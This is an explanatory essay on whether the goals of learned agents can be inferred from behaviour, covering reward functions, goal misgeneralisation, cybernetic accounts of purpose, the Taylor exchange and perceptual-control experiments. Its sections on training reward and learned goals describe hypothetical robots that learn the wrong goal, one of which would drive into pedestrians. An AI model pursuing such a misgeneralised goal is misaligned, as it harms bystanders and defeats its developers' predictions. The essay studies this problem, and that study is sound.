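# Whether the goals of learned agents with several objectives can be inferred from their behaviour

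## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. People constantly do this with one another, and several disciplines have tried to turn it into a method. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) traces the idea to the philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett and to rational choice theory in economics, both of which stress how much an observer can explain and predict by assigning goals to an agent. In 1943 the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, proposed that an observer can recognise a system's purpose by watching how it corrects its errors. This proposal fits a thermostat, which only has to keep the temperature near one value, much better than it fits an AI agent that has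 learned to balance several objectives.

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to a block of flats. It can take a fast route, which takes six minutes and crosses a busy road, or a safe route, which takes ten minutes and runs through a park. Over a month, it takes the fast route on most days and the safe route on the others. We want to infer from these choices what the robot is trying to do.

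Several answers fit the month's log. The robot may weigh minutes against risk on every trip, so that heavy traffic makes it favour the park. Or it may follow a rule to keep off the road whenever children are about and otherwise go as fast as possible. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, calls the first pattern a weighted compromise between goals and the second an if-else compromise. The two would produce different behaviour if a flood in the park turned the ten-minute detour into an hour on a day when children were about but the risk was slight. The robot that weighs time against risk would cross the road, and the robot with the rule would take the detour. The robot may also aim only for speed, and choose the park because it is quicker when the road is jammed. Or the software may pick a route at random.

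Some people would reject the question because they think software has no goals and only its owner does. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, accepts this for calculators and compilers but not for AI agents, because even an agent's operator asks what it was trying to do when it books the wrong flight. Levine relies on Dennett's "intentional stance", treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so predicts what it will do. This defence supports describing agents as having goals because the description is useful, but leaves open whether it is true.

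### Three questions in one

"What is it trying to do?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

- **Determinacy:** is there a fact about which goal the robot has, whether or not anyone can find it out?
- **Identifiability:** would the robot's behaviour, given stated assumptions about how goals produce actions, single that goal out?
- **Reliability:** does the goal that an observer infers predict what the robot does in new situations?

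Suppose a file in the robot's planning software sets a penalty of one point for each minute and a heavy penalty for crossing the road on ice. Anyone who opens the file can read the goal, so on most views there is a fact about what the goal is. But if an observer watches only from May to September, the log will look the same as it would without the ice penalty, and more summer data would not help. The log therefore does not identify the goal, even though the goal is determinate. An observer who settles on the simpler reading, with no ice penalty, will make wrong predictions about the robot's behaviour in January.

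Another kind of ambiguity does not make predictions less reliable. If a second robot has the same file with every score doubled, it will make the same choice as the first in every situation. No log of their choices can show which robot has which file, but a forecast based on either file is right for both. The same ambiguity appears in economics. As Levine explains, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet four consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised the average of some numerical utility. They also proved that these preferences determine the utility except for its scale and starting point.

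Knowing an agent's goal does not guarantee that an observer can predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows that it is maximising the patient's health, which also depends on blood pressure. The AI has correctly learned how often each treatment works among its present patients, but it then meets patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models of the disease that both reproduce every frequency in the existing data. Their equations imply that, under one model, the first treatment succeeds for one new patient in five and the second for four in five. Under the other model, the first succeeds for four in five and the second for two in five. The better treatment therefore depends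 on the model, and the existing data do not show which model the AI has learned. A false belief can also make an agent's behaviour hard to predict from its goal. In Levine's example, a pizza drone has the goal its owner hoped for but leaves the pizza in traffic because its map marks a highway as the delivery address.

An inferred goal can also predict behaviour reliably when there may be no single correct description of the system's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Part of their argument is that goals can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, the robot's goal might be to deliver the parcel, to deliver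 it to the right door, or to deliver it there before the customer leaves for work. If all three descriptions predict its trips equally well and nothing inside the robot favours one, it is hard to see what would make one of them *the* goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that several interpretations can be equally valid so long as each predicts well in its own context.

A method can also give a unique answer when there may be no fact about the agent's goal for that answer to match. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that infers an agent's desires, beliefs and current goal from its path. The program works with fixed sets of possible goals and beliefs, and it assumes that an agent with a goal takes something close to the shortest path to it. According to the paper, early stretches of a path fit several explanations, and the quantities to be inferred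 are not well defined if the behaviour does not come from beliefs, desires and intentions. A cruder program might have to label the delivery robot "speed" or "safety", whichever accounts for more of its trips, and it would produce a label even if the robot made its choices by tossing a coin. The data and assumptions together determine the label, so the goal counts as identifiable under those assumptions even though the label describes nothing in the robot.

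### States, policies and rewards

Most research on goal inference in AI uses a common mathematical frame, the **Markov decision process**. It describes an agent that acts step by step in a world where chance plays a part:

$$M = \langle S, A, T, R, \mu, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states the world can be in (for example, where the robot is and how heavy the traffic is), and $A$ is the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. $R$ and $\gamma$ concern scoring.

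A **policy** is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing an action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \text{the probability of action } a \text{ in state } s$$

An agent that sees only part of the state has to act on the history of what it has seen and done, so Levine writes its policy as $\pi(a \mid h)$, where $h$ is the history. An observer sees only a sample of the actions the policy produces, not the policy itself.

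A **reward function** assigns a number to each step:

$$R(s, a, s') \in \mathbb{R}$$

The **discounted return** adds up the rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ of a whole run, counting later ones for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ per minute, losing a point in the third minute reduces the return by $0.9^2 = 0.81$. An optimal policy has the highest average return.

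All this supposes a single score. An **objective** is one dimension of scoring, such as speed or safety, and for an agent with several of them Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, replace the number with a list of $d$ numbers, one for each objective:

$$\mathbf{R}(s, a, s') \in \mathbb{R}^d, \qquad d \ge 2$$

The return also becomes a list. Suppose the robot loses one point of speed for every minute of travel and one point of safety for crossing the road, which it does in the third minute of the fast route. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the fast route returns $(-4.69, -0.81)$ and the safe route returns $(-6.51, 0)$. The fast route is better on speed and the safe route is better on safety, so the returns alone do not determine which is better overall. Hayes and colleagues point out that lists of values give only a partial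 ordering of policies; a full ranking needs a further rule, such as a weight on each objective.

Combining the objectives into one number beforehand hides how the agent traded them off, which is what an observer would most like to know. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a household robot why it ran into a vase instead of swerving. A robot with a single score can say only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. A robot with separate scores could say that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point.

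*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that with a single objective there is always at least one optimal policy that takes the same action every time it is in the same state. A robot that maximises one score therefore never needs to alternate between the two routes. If it alternates in what looks like the same state, the routes may be equally good, the observer may have left something out of the state (such as traffic), or the policy may not be optimal. With several objectives, alternating may also be what the goal requires, because a random mixture can be better than every fixed choice. For example, if the goal is to make as few road crossings as possible while keeping the average delivery time to eight minutes or less, the robot does best by taking each route half the time.

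### Instruction, training reward and learned goal

Engineers use a reward function to train an agent, and observers use one to represent the goal that the agent ends up with. These two reward functions are easy to confuse, but they may differ from each other, and either may differ from what people told the agent to do.

Suppose the robot's written instruction is to deliver quickly and endanger nobody. This instruction can differ from what its writers meant, and Kokotajlo lists the two separately, since even the longest specification leaves gaps. To train the robot, an engineer turns the instruction into a training reward that subtracts one point per minute and fifty points whenever the bumper registers a contact. This reward doesn't penalise the robot for making pedestrians leap out of its way. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls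 a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards don't match its designer's preferences.

Training then adjusts the policy until it scores well, but it does not copy the reward function into the robot. If every contact on the training streets happened at a zebra crossing, a policy that avoids painted stripes earns the same score as one that avoids people, and training may produce either. In a town where the crossings have no stripes, a robot that learned to avoid stripes would drive into pedestrians. Levine warns that an agent often does not adopt the reward function it was trained on as its own goal, especially when it is used in conditions that differ from training.

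The technical name for this is goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term only for a system that can still do the intended task in the new setting but whose behaviour there fits another goal, so a robot that merely gets stuck against a kerb does not count. This fault is separate from a badly written reward, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both at once. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the training reward the "intended objective" and the reward that the agent appears to optimise the "behavioral objective". Each of these is a complete scoring of outcomes, not one dimension of it.

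There is less agreement on what a learned goal is. For Shah and colleagues, behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there. The system need not represent the goal internally, and the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. Ngo and colleagues define a narrower notion, in which a policy has an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A robot that replays the routes of human couriers from a stored table could have a goal in the first sense but would lack one in the second. Watching the robot do a task well is enough to show that its behaviour fits the goal in that setting, but is only evidence about whether it selects behaviour in the way the narrower definition requires.

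### Why the inference matters for AI

Developers test an AI system in some situations and release it into others. The test record covers only the situations tested, but if it supports inferring a goal, that goal can help predict behaviour in new ones. For example, someone who knows a robot's goal can predict something about what it will do on streets it has never driven. Bellot and colleagues give this as the reason to ascribe goals and beliefs to AI systems, since doing so could allow predictions even where comprehensive safety testing is not feasible.

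A prediction can be useful without being complete. Bellot and colleagues call a system *strongly* predictable in a new situation if the evidence rules out every decision but one, and *weakly* predictable if it rules out at least one. The depot manager doesn't need to know exactly how the robot trades minutes against risk, provided the log rules out its ever taking the motorway. But Bellot and colleagues conclude that an observer who can say nothing about how the training reward relates to the learned goal can infer nothing about what the system will choose in a new environment.

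## How did cybernetics define purpose by behaviour?

The founders of cybernetics wanted a way to recognise purpose without knowing how an object had been trained. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed to ignore what is inside an object and decide whether its behaviour is purposeful by studying how its actions relate to events around it. They described amoebas, cats, people and torpedoes in the same terms. An observer who wants to infer an AI system's goal usually has more to go on, because they know something about how people trained it.

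According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow tried during the Second World War to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between a present state and an intended one. Engineers had long built machines that do this. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes the governor that James Watt invented for the steam engine in 1788. When the engine speeds up, two metal balls on a spinning shaft swing outwards, which reduces the flow of steam and slows the engine down again. The 1943 essay extended the same description to animals and people.

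### Input, output and kinds of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues define *output* as any change that an object produces in its surroundings, and *input* as any outside event that modifies the object. In their "behavioristic" method, they examine the output and its relation to the input, and leave the object's internal structure to a separate "functional" method. This lets them describe machines and organisms in the same way, although machines are mostly metal and organisms are mostly protein and other colloids. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, quotes a later remark by two of the three that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. A behavioural description therefore doesn't reveal the mechanism. For an AI agent, it describes only the policy.

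On this definition, any outwardly detectable change in an object counts as behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues divided behaviour into classes step by step to make the term useful. Each row of this table divides the first class named in the row above.

| Division | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object supplies the energy for its output | A thrown object and a soaring bird are passive |
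| Purposeful or random | Whether an observer may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful; a roulette wheel is random |
| With or without feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way | A machine steering by a moving light has feedback; a snake striking at a frog has none |
| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object acts on an estimate of where its goal will be | A cat runs to where the mouse is heading; an amoeba just follows the source |

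Predictive behaviour can also be divided into orders, by how many paths have to be foreseen. The cat has to foresee only the mouse's path, while someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in being able to make higher-order predictions. They admitted that their divisions were arbitrary and that many others were possible.

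Whether behaviour is purposeful or random depends on what counts as a goal. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For the torpedo, that condition is hitting the ship. A roulette wheel has no such condition, because its makers design it to be purposeless. A clock runs in an orderly way and people build it for a purpose, but the paper doesn't count its performance as purposeful, because its movement isn't directed toward any specific final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random. A thing's own behaviour may therefore lack the purpose that people have in making or using it.

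### The place of interpretation

Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They conceded that the words "may be interpreted" might seem too vague to be useful, and even described the definition as "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because people acting voluntarily choose a goal, not the individual movements that achieve it. Someone who takes a drink decides to bring the glass to their mouth, and does not command particular muscles to contract in a particular order. They argued that the purpose of a voluntary act is therefore "a physiological fact" and not an arbitrary interpretation.

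This defence fits poorly with their behaviouristic method, which leaves out facts about the inside of a person, including physiological facts about purpose. But if purpose is only what an observer may read into the record of behaviour, it is hard to see what limits the interpretation. When a clock's spring runs down and the hands stop at ten past four, an observer could interpret the whole preceding week of ticking as directed at that position. Objecting that the clock was not striving to reach ten past four would not help, because striving is what the definition was supposed to explain.

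The authors used feedback to make their account more precise. They thought *teleology*, or explanation by ends or purposes, had fallen into discredit because people took it to mean that a later event could cause an earlier one. They redefined teleological behaviour as purposeful behaviour that the system controls by negative feedback. In such a system, the object's behaviour depends on the error, which is the difference between its present state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose". Negative feedback works against this error, while positive feedback adds to the original signal, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

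A feedback loop is a circle of ordinary causes and effects, so it doesn't require the future to act on the present. *The Engineering of Purpose* illustrates this with a toilet tank. After a flush, the float drops and opens a valve, and water comes in and lifts the float, which closes the valve.

Feedback can also fail, but the way the errors change still gives an observer some idea of the goal. In an example from the 1943 essay, a machine follows a moving light but turns too far. The light then produces a stronger signal to turn back, the machine overshoots on the other side, and the swings widen until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

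The essay is not quite consistent about whether purpose requires negative feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need it, but it also describes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, which includes a snake's strike at a frog. Nahas explains this as an ambiguity about feedback, since a signal from the frog starts the strike, but such signals keep correcting the movement only in teleological behaviour.

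The definition of the error also depends on interpretation, because an observer can measure the object's present state but still has to find out which final state to compare it with.

### Two readings from a heated room

Rosenblueth and colleagues gave no equations, but a simple heating system shows how an observer could find that missing state. Let $x$ be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius and $r$ the reference value, the temperature set on the thermostat. The disturbance $d$ is the temperature the room would have with the heater off, and the output $o$ is the number of degrees the heater adds. The loop gain $G$ is the number of degrees of heating the system supplies per degree of error. When the room has settled,

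$$x = o + d, \qquad o = G(r - x)$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives $x = G(r - x) + d$, and collecting the terms in $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{Gr + d}{1 + G}$$

With $r = 20$ and $G = 100$, a mild day and a freezing day look like this:

| | Disturbance $d$ | Room temperature $x$ | Heater output $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild day | 10 | 19.90 | 9.90 |
| Freezing day | −10 | 19.70 | 29.70 |

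The disturbance changes by 20 degrees but the room by only a fifth of a degree, because the heater's output triples. The output alone is a poor guide to the goal. It equals $G(r - d)/(1 + G)$, so each degree of cold adds 0.99 degrees of heating, and a graph of the output is nearly the weather graph upside down. Someone who saw only the fuel bills might think the heater was for burning fuel in winter. The evidence for its goal is that the room temperature hardly changes when the weather does, and an observer needs both input and output to see this.

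The room never settles at exactly 20 degrees, because with no error there would be no heating. An observer who takes the goal to be the condition the system actually reaches would answer 19.90 on one day and 19.70 on the other. But if the observer also knows the two disturbances, the two settled readings are enough to work out both the gain and the reference value:

$$1 + G = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{x_1 - x_2}, \qquad r = x_1 + \frac{x_1 - d_1}{G}$$

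Before rounding, the two room temperatures differ by 0.198 degrees. Dividing 20 by this gives 101, so $G = 100$. The observer can then calculate the setting, without opening the thermostat, as $r = 19.901 + 9.901/100 = 20.00$.

A single reading would not have been enough, because a weak heater with $r = 29.80$ and $G = 1$ would also hold the room at 19.90 on the mild day. On the freezing day, however, it would let the temperature drop to 9.90. The observer needs readings from both days to tell the two heaters apart, much as an observer of the delivery robot needs to see some ice to detect its ice penalty.

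Small measurement errors affect the estimate of the gain $G$ much more than the estimate of the target temperature $r$. If each room reading may be wrong by up to 0.05 degrees, the estimate of $r$ still lies between about 19.9 and 20.1, but the estimate of $G$ could be anything from about 66 to 199. This uncertainty would matter more if two heating systems with different targets shared the room, because their gains would help determine where between the two targets the temperature settled.

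The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The observer already knows that the controlled variable is the room's temperature. Discovering this takes an experiment of its own, known as the test for the controlled variable.
- The loop is linear, so heating always rises in proportion to the error. If the heater could add no more than 25 degrees, the room would settle at 15 on the freezing day, and the formulas would give a gain of about 3 and a reference value of about 23.1.
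- The observer measures the disturbances correctly. If sunshine makes the true disturbance −5 on the freezing day but the observer records −10, the estimated gain rises to about 134, although the estimate of $r$ barely moves.
- The setting and the gain stay the same between readings. If someone turns the dial down to 19.8 for the freezing day, the estimated gain falls by half.

The calculation also assumes that the system senses the room's temperature. A heater with only an outdoor thermometer could follow a fixed rule, supplying $100(20 - d)/101$ degrees of heating, and produce the same room temperatures as the thermostat in any weather. In the 1943 classification, it would belong with the snake, because it has no signal from the goal to correct it. An observer could tell the two systems apart by opening a window on the mild day so that the room loses another five degrees. The thermostat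 would keep the room at 19.85 degrees. The other heater would not detect the change, and the room would fall to 14.90 degrees.

### The exchange with Richard Taylor

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) noted that behaviour was defined as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, so even a static object would count as "behaving" if the things around it moved. He also noted that the definition of a goal depends on "correlation", which is left undefined. He assumed it had its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a great many final conditions could count as goals.

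Taylor also used their torpedo example to argue against them. Suppose the torpedo has no target-seeking mechanism, but a rope tied to its nose pulls it to the ship. If something knocks the torpedo off course, the rope corrects it. This torpedo seems to meet the definition of a purposeful machine, but few people would say it was seeking the ship.

The mathematics of the heated room supports Taylor here. A ring on a straight track is tied between two ideal springs, one fixed at the 20-centimetre mark and the other, a hundred times weaker, fixed at a mark $d$. The ring comes to rest at $(100 \times 20 + d)/101$, which is the formula for the room temperature. An observer who moved the weak spring and took two readings could calculate a "reference value" of 20 and a "gain" of 100, although the ring has no goal in any ordinary sense. So fitting the equation is not enough to show purpose. The 1943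 essay could still exclude the ring and the towed torpedo. Under its classification, only active behaviour could be purposeful, and both are passive because neither supplies its own energy.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor that October, without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They complained that he objected to nearly everything in the original essay, including its claim that a system may reach a final condition, and they dismissed some of his points as merely verbal. They also changed the classification, which, according to Nahas, now allowed passive behaviour to be purposeful, with a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. There is some sense in treating a compass needle like other self-correcting systems, because it returns to north after a push. But the change gives up the easiest answer to Taylor's torpedo, because lacking its own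 energy no longer rules an object out.

Their case for treating people and machines alike was stronger. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they imagine a car following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical senses and controls replaced the human driver. It would be arbitrary to accept the car's turns as evidence of purpose when a person is driving but not when a machine is. But the example doesn't show that purpose is nothing more than such turns. They also state the purpose at the outset, whereas a bystander who saw only the start of the chase might think the driver wanted to return the man's wallet.

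Taylor published a rejoinder the same year. He agreed that the reply had clarified the position, and that Rosenblueth and Wiener were right to rebuke him for not saying what he meant by purpose. He now analysed purpose in terms of belief and desire, an approach he credited to Ducasse's *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. The agent need not be aware of the belief. If a man's chair collapses under him, we can say that he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that the cybernetic thesis was not new, since the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical one in 1917, which included the examples of thermostats and steam governors. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry provisionally defined purpose by the agreement of an action with the agent's expectation, which also requires something like belief.

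Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without relying tacitly on human purposes, and he thought it plausible that any state a process actually ends in could be called its goal. This is a serious objection to the 1943 definition, which says only that a goal is a final condition of a certain kind, but it is less damaging to an account based on feedback. In the heated room, the observer can work out that the goal is 20 degrees without asking what the householder wanted, even though the room does not settle at 20 or any other single temperature. The observer did have to assume, however, that the room's temperature was the variable to watch. The thermostat also holds the temperature of its own sensor steady, and the calculation does not show which of these is the goal and which is a side effect. The philosopher Israel Scheffler later raised a similar worry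 about systems to which several goals could be ascribed.

Taylor also remarked that people don't need to watch their own behaviour to know their purposes. If so, at least some purposes are more than an observer's interpretation. Rosenblueth and his co-authors had accepted this when they called the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact. But this doesn't help an observer decide whether a torpedo has a purpose, or what that purpose is.

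Bringing in belief exposes a limit of the feedback method. Suppose a thermostat's dial is set to 22 degrees, but its sensor reads two degrees too high. If the room is at $x$ degrees, the heater acts on an error of $22 - (x + 2) = 20 - x$, so it heats the room exactly as an accurate thermostat set to 20 would. The method therefore gives a reference value of 20 for both thermostats. One could say that the faulty thermostat's goal is 20 degrees, or that its goal is 22 degrees and it has something like a false belief about the room. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour until someone replaces the sensor with an accurate one. The room will then warm to nearly 22 degrees, as the second description predicts.

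## How can an experiment find the variable a system controls?

The calculation in the heated room could not show whether the thermostat controls the room's temperature or its own sensor's. Someone could find out by strapping an ice pack to the sensor. A powerful enough heater would run until the sensor was back near 20 degrees, by which time the room would be far too hot. This would show that the thermostat controls the sensor's temperature and opposes changes in the room's temperature only when they reach the sensor.

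William Powers turned this kind of interference into a general method, the **test for the controlled variable**. It is part of his *perceptual control theory*, in which organisms act to keep what they perceive close to internal reference values. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) complained that cybernetics had described control from the standpoint of a machine's user, who cares about the room, even though a system can control only what it senses. Most of the evidence on the test comes from supporters of the theory, including Powers, the psychologist Richard Marken and the neuroscientist Henry Yin. An experimenter can use the test without accepting that all behaviour works this way.

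### The steps of the test

Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, set out nine steps for readers of a home-computing magazine, and Marken (2008), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, later gave a version with seven. Their common core is a loop:

1. Guess which variable the system controls, and define it in a way that allows measurement.
2. Predict how a disturbance would change the variable if nothing opposed it.
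3. Apply the disturbance.
4. Compare the actual change with the prediction. If they are about the same, the system does not control the variable, so revise the guess and start again.
5. If the actual change is much smaller, the guess may be right. Try other disturbances, and look for whatever is opposing them.

An offer of help can serve as a disturbance, just as a physical push can. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, imagines a man carrying a sofa from a truck to his living room. If he is doing it to tire himself out, he will turn down an offer of help. If he wants the sofa indoors, he will accept the offer, but he will object if someone starts carrying the sofa back to the truck.

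Powers gives the example of a statue that hardly tilts when someone pushes it. An iron rod may be bracing it from behind, in which case the prediction that it would tilt further was wrong and nothing is controlling the statue. The same reasoning applies to the ring held between two springs, which fitted the thermostat's equation so well. Anyone who knows how strong the springs are will predict that the ring barely moves, so there is no gap between predicted and actual movement to explain.

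Suppose, however, that the base of the statue tilts to counter every push. The experimenter then has to find out what the system senses. In Powers's story, the experimenter covers a nearby photocell, which turns on the floodlights but leaves the statue as steady as before. He then disconnects four strain gauges in the base, and the next push tilts the statue. The system was sensing where the statue's weight pressed on the base, which is related to the statue's angle but not identical to it. Powers does not count the test as passed if the experimenter finds no sensor, or blocks one without loss of control. This is a stricter standard than the 1943 essay's, and an observer who can only watch from outside may be unable to meet it.

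### Area or perimeter?

Marken (2014), in *Control of Size*, offers the test as an online game. For one minute, a rectangle on the screen keeps changing height. The player moves a mouse to change its width, and tries to keep the rectangle the same size as a circle. "Size" could mean the area, which is width times height, or the perimeter, which is twice their sum. The program scores each candidate with a stability factor:

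$$S = 1 - \frac{V_{\text{obs}}}{V_{\text{exp}}}$$

$V_{\text{obs}}$ is the candidate's observed variance, and $V_{\text{exp}}$ is the variance it would have had without control. $S$ is close to 1 for a variable that the player controls well and close to 0 for one that the player does not affect systematically.

Here is how the numbers might look for a player who holds the area at exactly 100 square units:

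| Height | Width the player chooses | Resulting perimeter | Perimeter if the width had stayed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 5 | 50 | 60 |

The area never varies, so its stability factor is 1. The perimeter has a variance of 22.2 against an expected 155.6, so its stability factor is 0.86, although the player is paying no attention to it. With heights of 8, 10 and 12.5, the perimeter's factor would rise to 0.98, and a slightly unsteady hand would be enough to hide the difference between the candidates. According to *Control of Size*, area and perimeter usually rise and fall together, so controlling one also steadies the other. The experimenter needs disturbances large enough to make the two vary differently.

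The shape of the player's response is a second clue. A player who holds the area constant makes the width follow the curve $w = 100/h$, while one who holds the perimeter constant makes it follow a straight line. Neither clue helps much if the player controls the rectangle badly, and Marken says he finds the perimeter particularly hard to control.

An experimenter can also change what an action achieves without directly disturbing the variable. Yin and his colleagues trained six hungry rats to press a lever for food, then raised the average number of presses required per pellet from 5 to 10 and then to 20. The rats pressed faster and kept earning pellets at a fairly constant rate. Yin concluded that they were controlling the rate of pellets. But every pellet weighed 45 milligrams, so the weight of food earned per minute was equally steady. Doubling the size of the pellets would show which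 of the two the rats were controlling.

A guess about the controlled variable can survive several disturbances and fail on a new one. McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed in 1995 that a baseball fielder runs so as to keep the image of the ball moving in a straight line, and footage from a camera on the fielder's shoulder was consistent with this. According to Marken, researchers then tested the idea on dogs chasing frisbees, which fly much less regularly than balls, and found that the path of the image was no longer straight. They described it as a series of straight segments, but Marken thought they should have dropped the hypothesis. He suggested that the fielder controls two variables, the vertical speed of the image and its sideways displacement, and a model based on these moved much as real fielders did. The frisbee results count against the original hypothesis only if dogs and people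 chase things in the same way.

### Distance or angle?

A tracking experiment from 2013 dealt with a harder case, in which the participants had no way of opposing the disturbance that separated the candidates. A target moved unpredictably up and down a screen, and the participant used a mouse to keep a cursor level with it. The obvious guess is that people doing this control the vertical distance between target and cursor. But they could instead be controlling the angle of the line that joins them. If $t$ and $c$ are the heights of the target and the cursor, and $s$ is the horizontal separation between them, the candidates are

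$$p_1 = k(t - c), \qquad p_2 = \arctan\frac{t - c}{s}$$

where $k$ is a constant. Both are zero when the cursor is level with the target. If the separation is fixed, the angle also grows whenever the distance does, so the two are very hard to tell apart. On a trial with a separation of 980 pixels, or 20 centimetres, a computer model that controlled distance and another that controlled angle both moved the cursor much as the person had.

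Two participants each completed ten one-minute trials, one with an easy, slow-moving target and one with a difficult, fast-moving target at each of five horizontal separations from 0 to 980 pixels. Changing the separation changes the angle but not the vertical distance. The participants could not move the cursor sideways, so the experiment could not use the usual check for opposition. Instead, it compared their performance with what each model would do.

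The models differ because the same error makes a smaller angle when the cursor is further away. With the cursor 20 pixels too low, the angle is 11.3 degrees at a separation of 100 pixels but only 1.2 degrees at 980. A system that controls the angle therefore responds more weakly to the error at larger separations (its loop gain falls) and tracks less closely. A system that controls distance should track about equally well at every separation.

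Both participants got worse at tracking as the separation grew. The angle model reproduced this pattern with an average R² of .99, compared with .51 for the distance model. R² is the squared correlation between the model's performance and the person's, and 1 is a perfect correlation. It slightly overstates the angle model's fit because it measures only whether performance changed with separation in the same way. At every separation, the angle model tracked much better than the people did.

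Both models could be adjusted to match the participants' overall performance. Adding random noise to the angle model's movements, at 3% of their range, lowered its performance to the human level. The distance model needed a threshold below which it did not respond to an error, and this threshold had to widen with the separation. With four threshold widths chosen to fit the data, the distance model matched overall performance as well as the noisy angle model did.

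Varying the separation ruled out the simple distance model, but it could not rule out every model based on distance. The angle model is preferable partly because it is simpler. It needed one extra number, while the distance model needed four, and nothing in the distance model explains why the threshold should widen. The detailed movements also fitted the angle model better. At wide separations, the threshold model kept the cursor at a steady offset from the target, while the participants swung more widely about the target, as the noisy angle model did. For both participants, the angle model was significantly closer to the actual path of the cursor.

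That is good evidence against the threshold model. It is weaker evidence against distance itself, because a different distance model, in which perception becomes noisier with separation, might also produce wider swings. The experiment did not test such a model, and it had only two participants.

### Why watching is not enough

In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) tested how well people can identify someone's aim by watching them. They filmed two people at a whiteboard, each with a pen in one loop of a figure-of-eight rubber band. The volunteer on the left had been told privately to keep the knot in the middle of the band over a dot on the board. Whenever the demonstrator on the right moved his pen, the volunteer had to move the opposite way to keep the knot in place, so the pens drew mirror-image scribbles. Viewers watched the 32-second video and wrote down what they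 thought the volunteer's instruction was.

None of the 102 viewers in the first study gave the right answer. Many thought that the volunteer was copying the demonstrator or doing the opposite, and others saw a drawing, such as a horse, a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. In a second study, held online, the introduction mentioned that the band had a knot in it. Of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before, 26 (13%) gave the right answer. In the third study, 5 of the 40 viewers told to watch the knot and 4 of the 39 told to watch the volunteer's pen gave the right answer, which is not a significant difference.

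Willett and colleagues conclude that the failure is not just due to where people look. Their third study supports this only modestly. Viewers in the knot group said they had looked at the pen for nearly as long as the knot, and with so few right answers, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from watching the knot. The online study gives stronger support: 139 of the 203 new viewers found the true answer highly believable once they had read it and watched the video again, so they could recognise the aim even though most of them had not thought of it.

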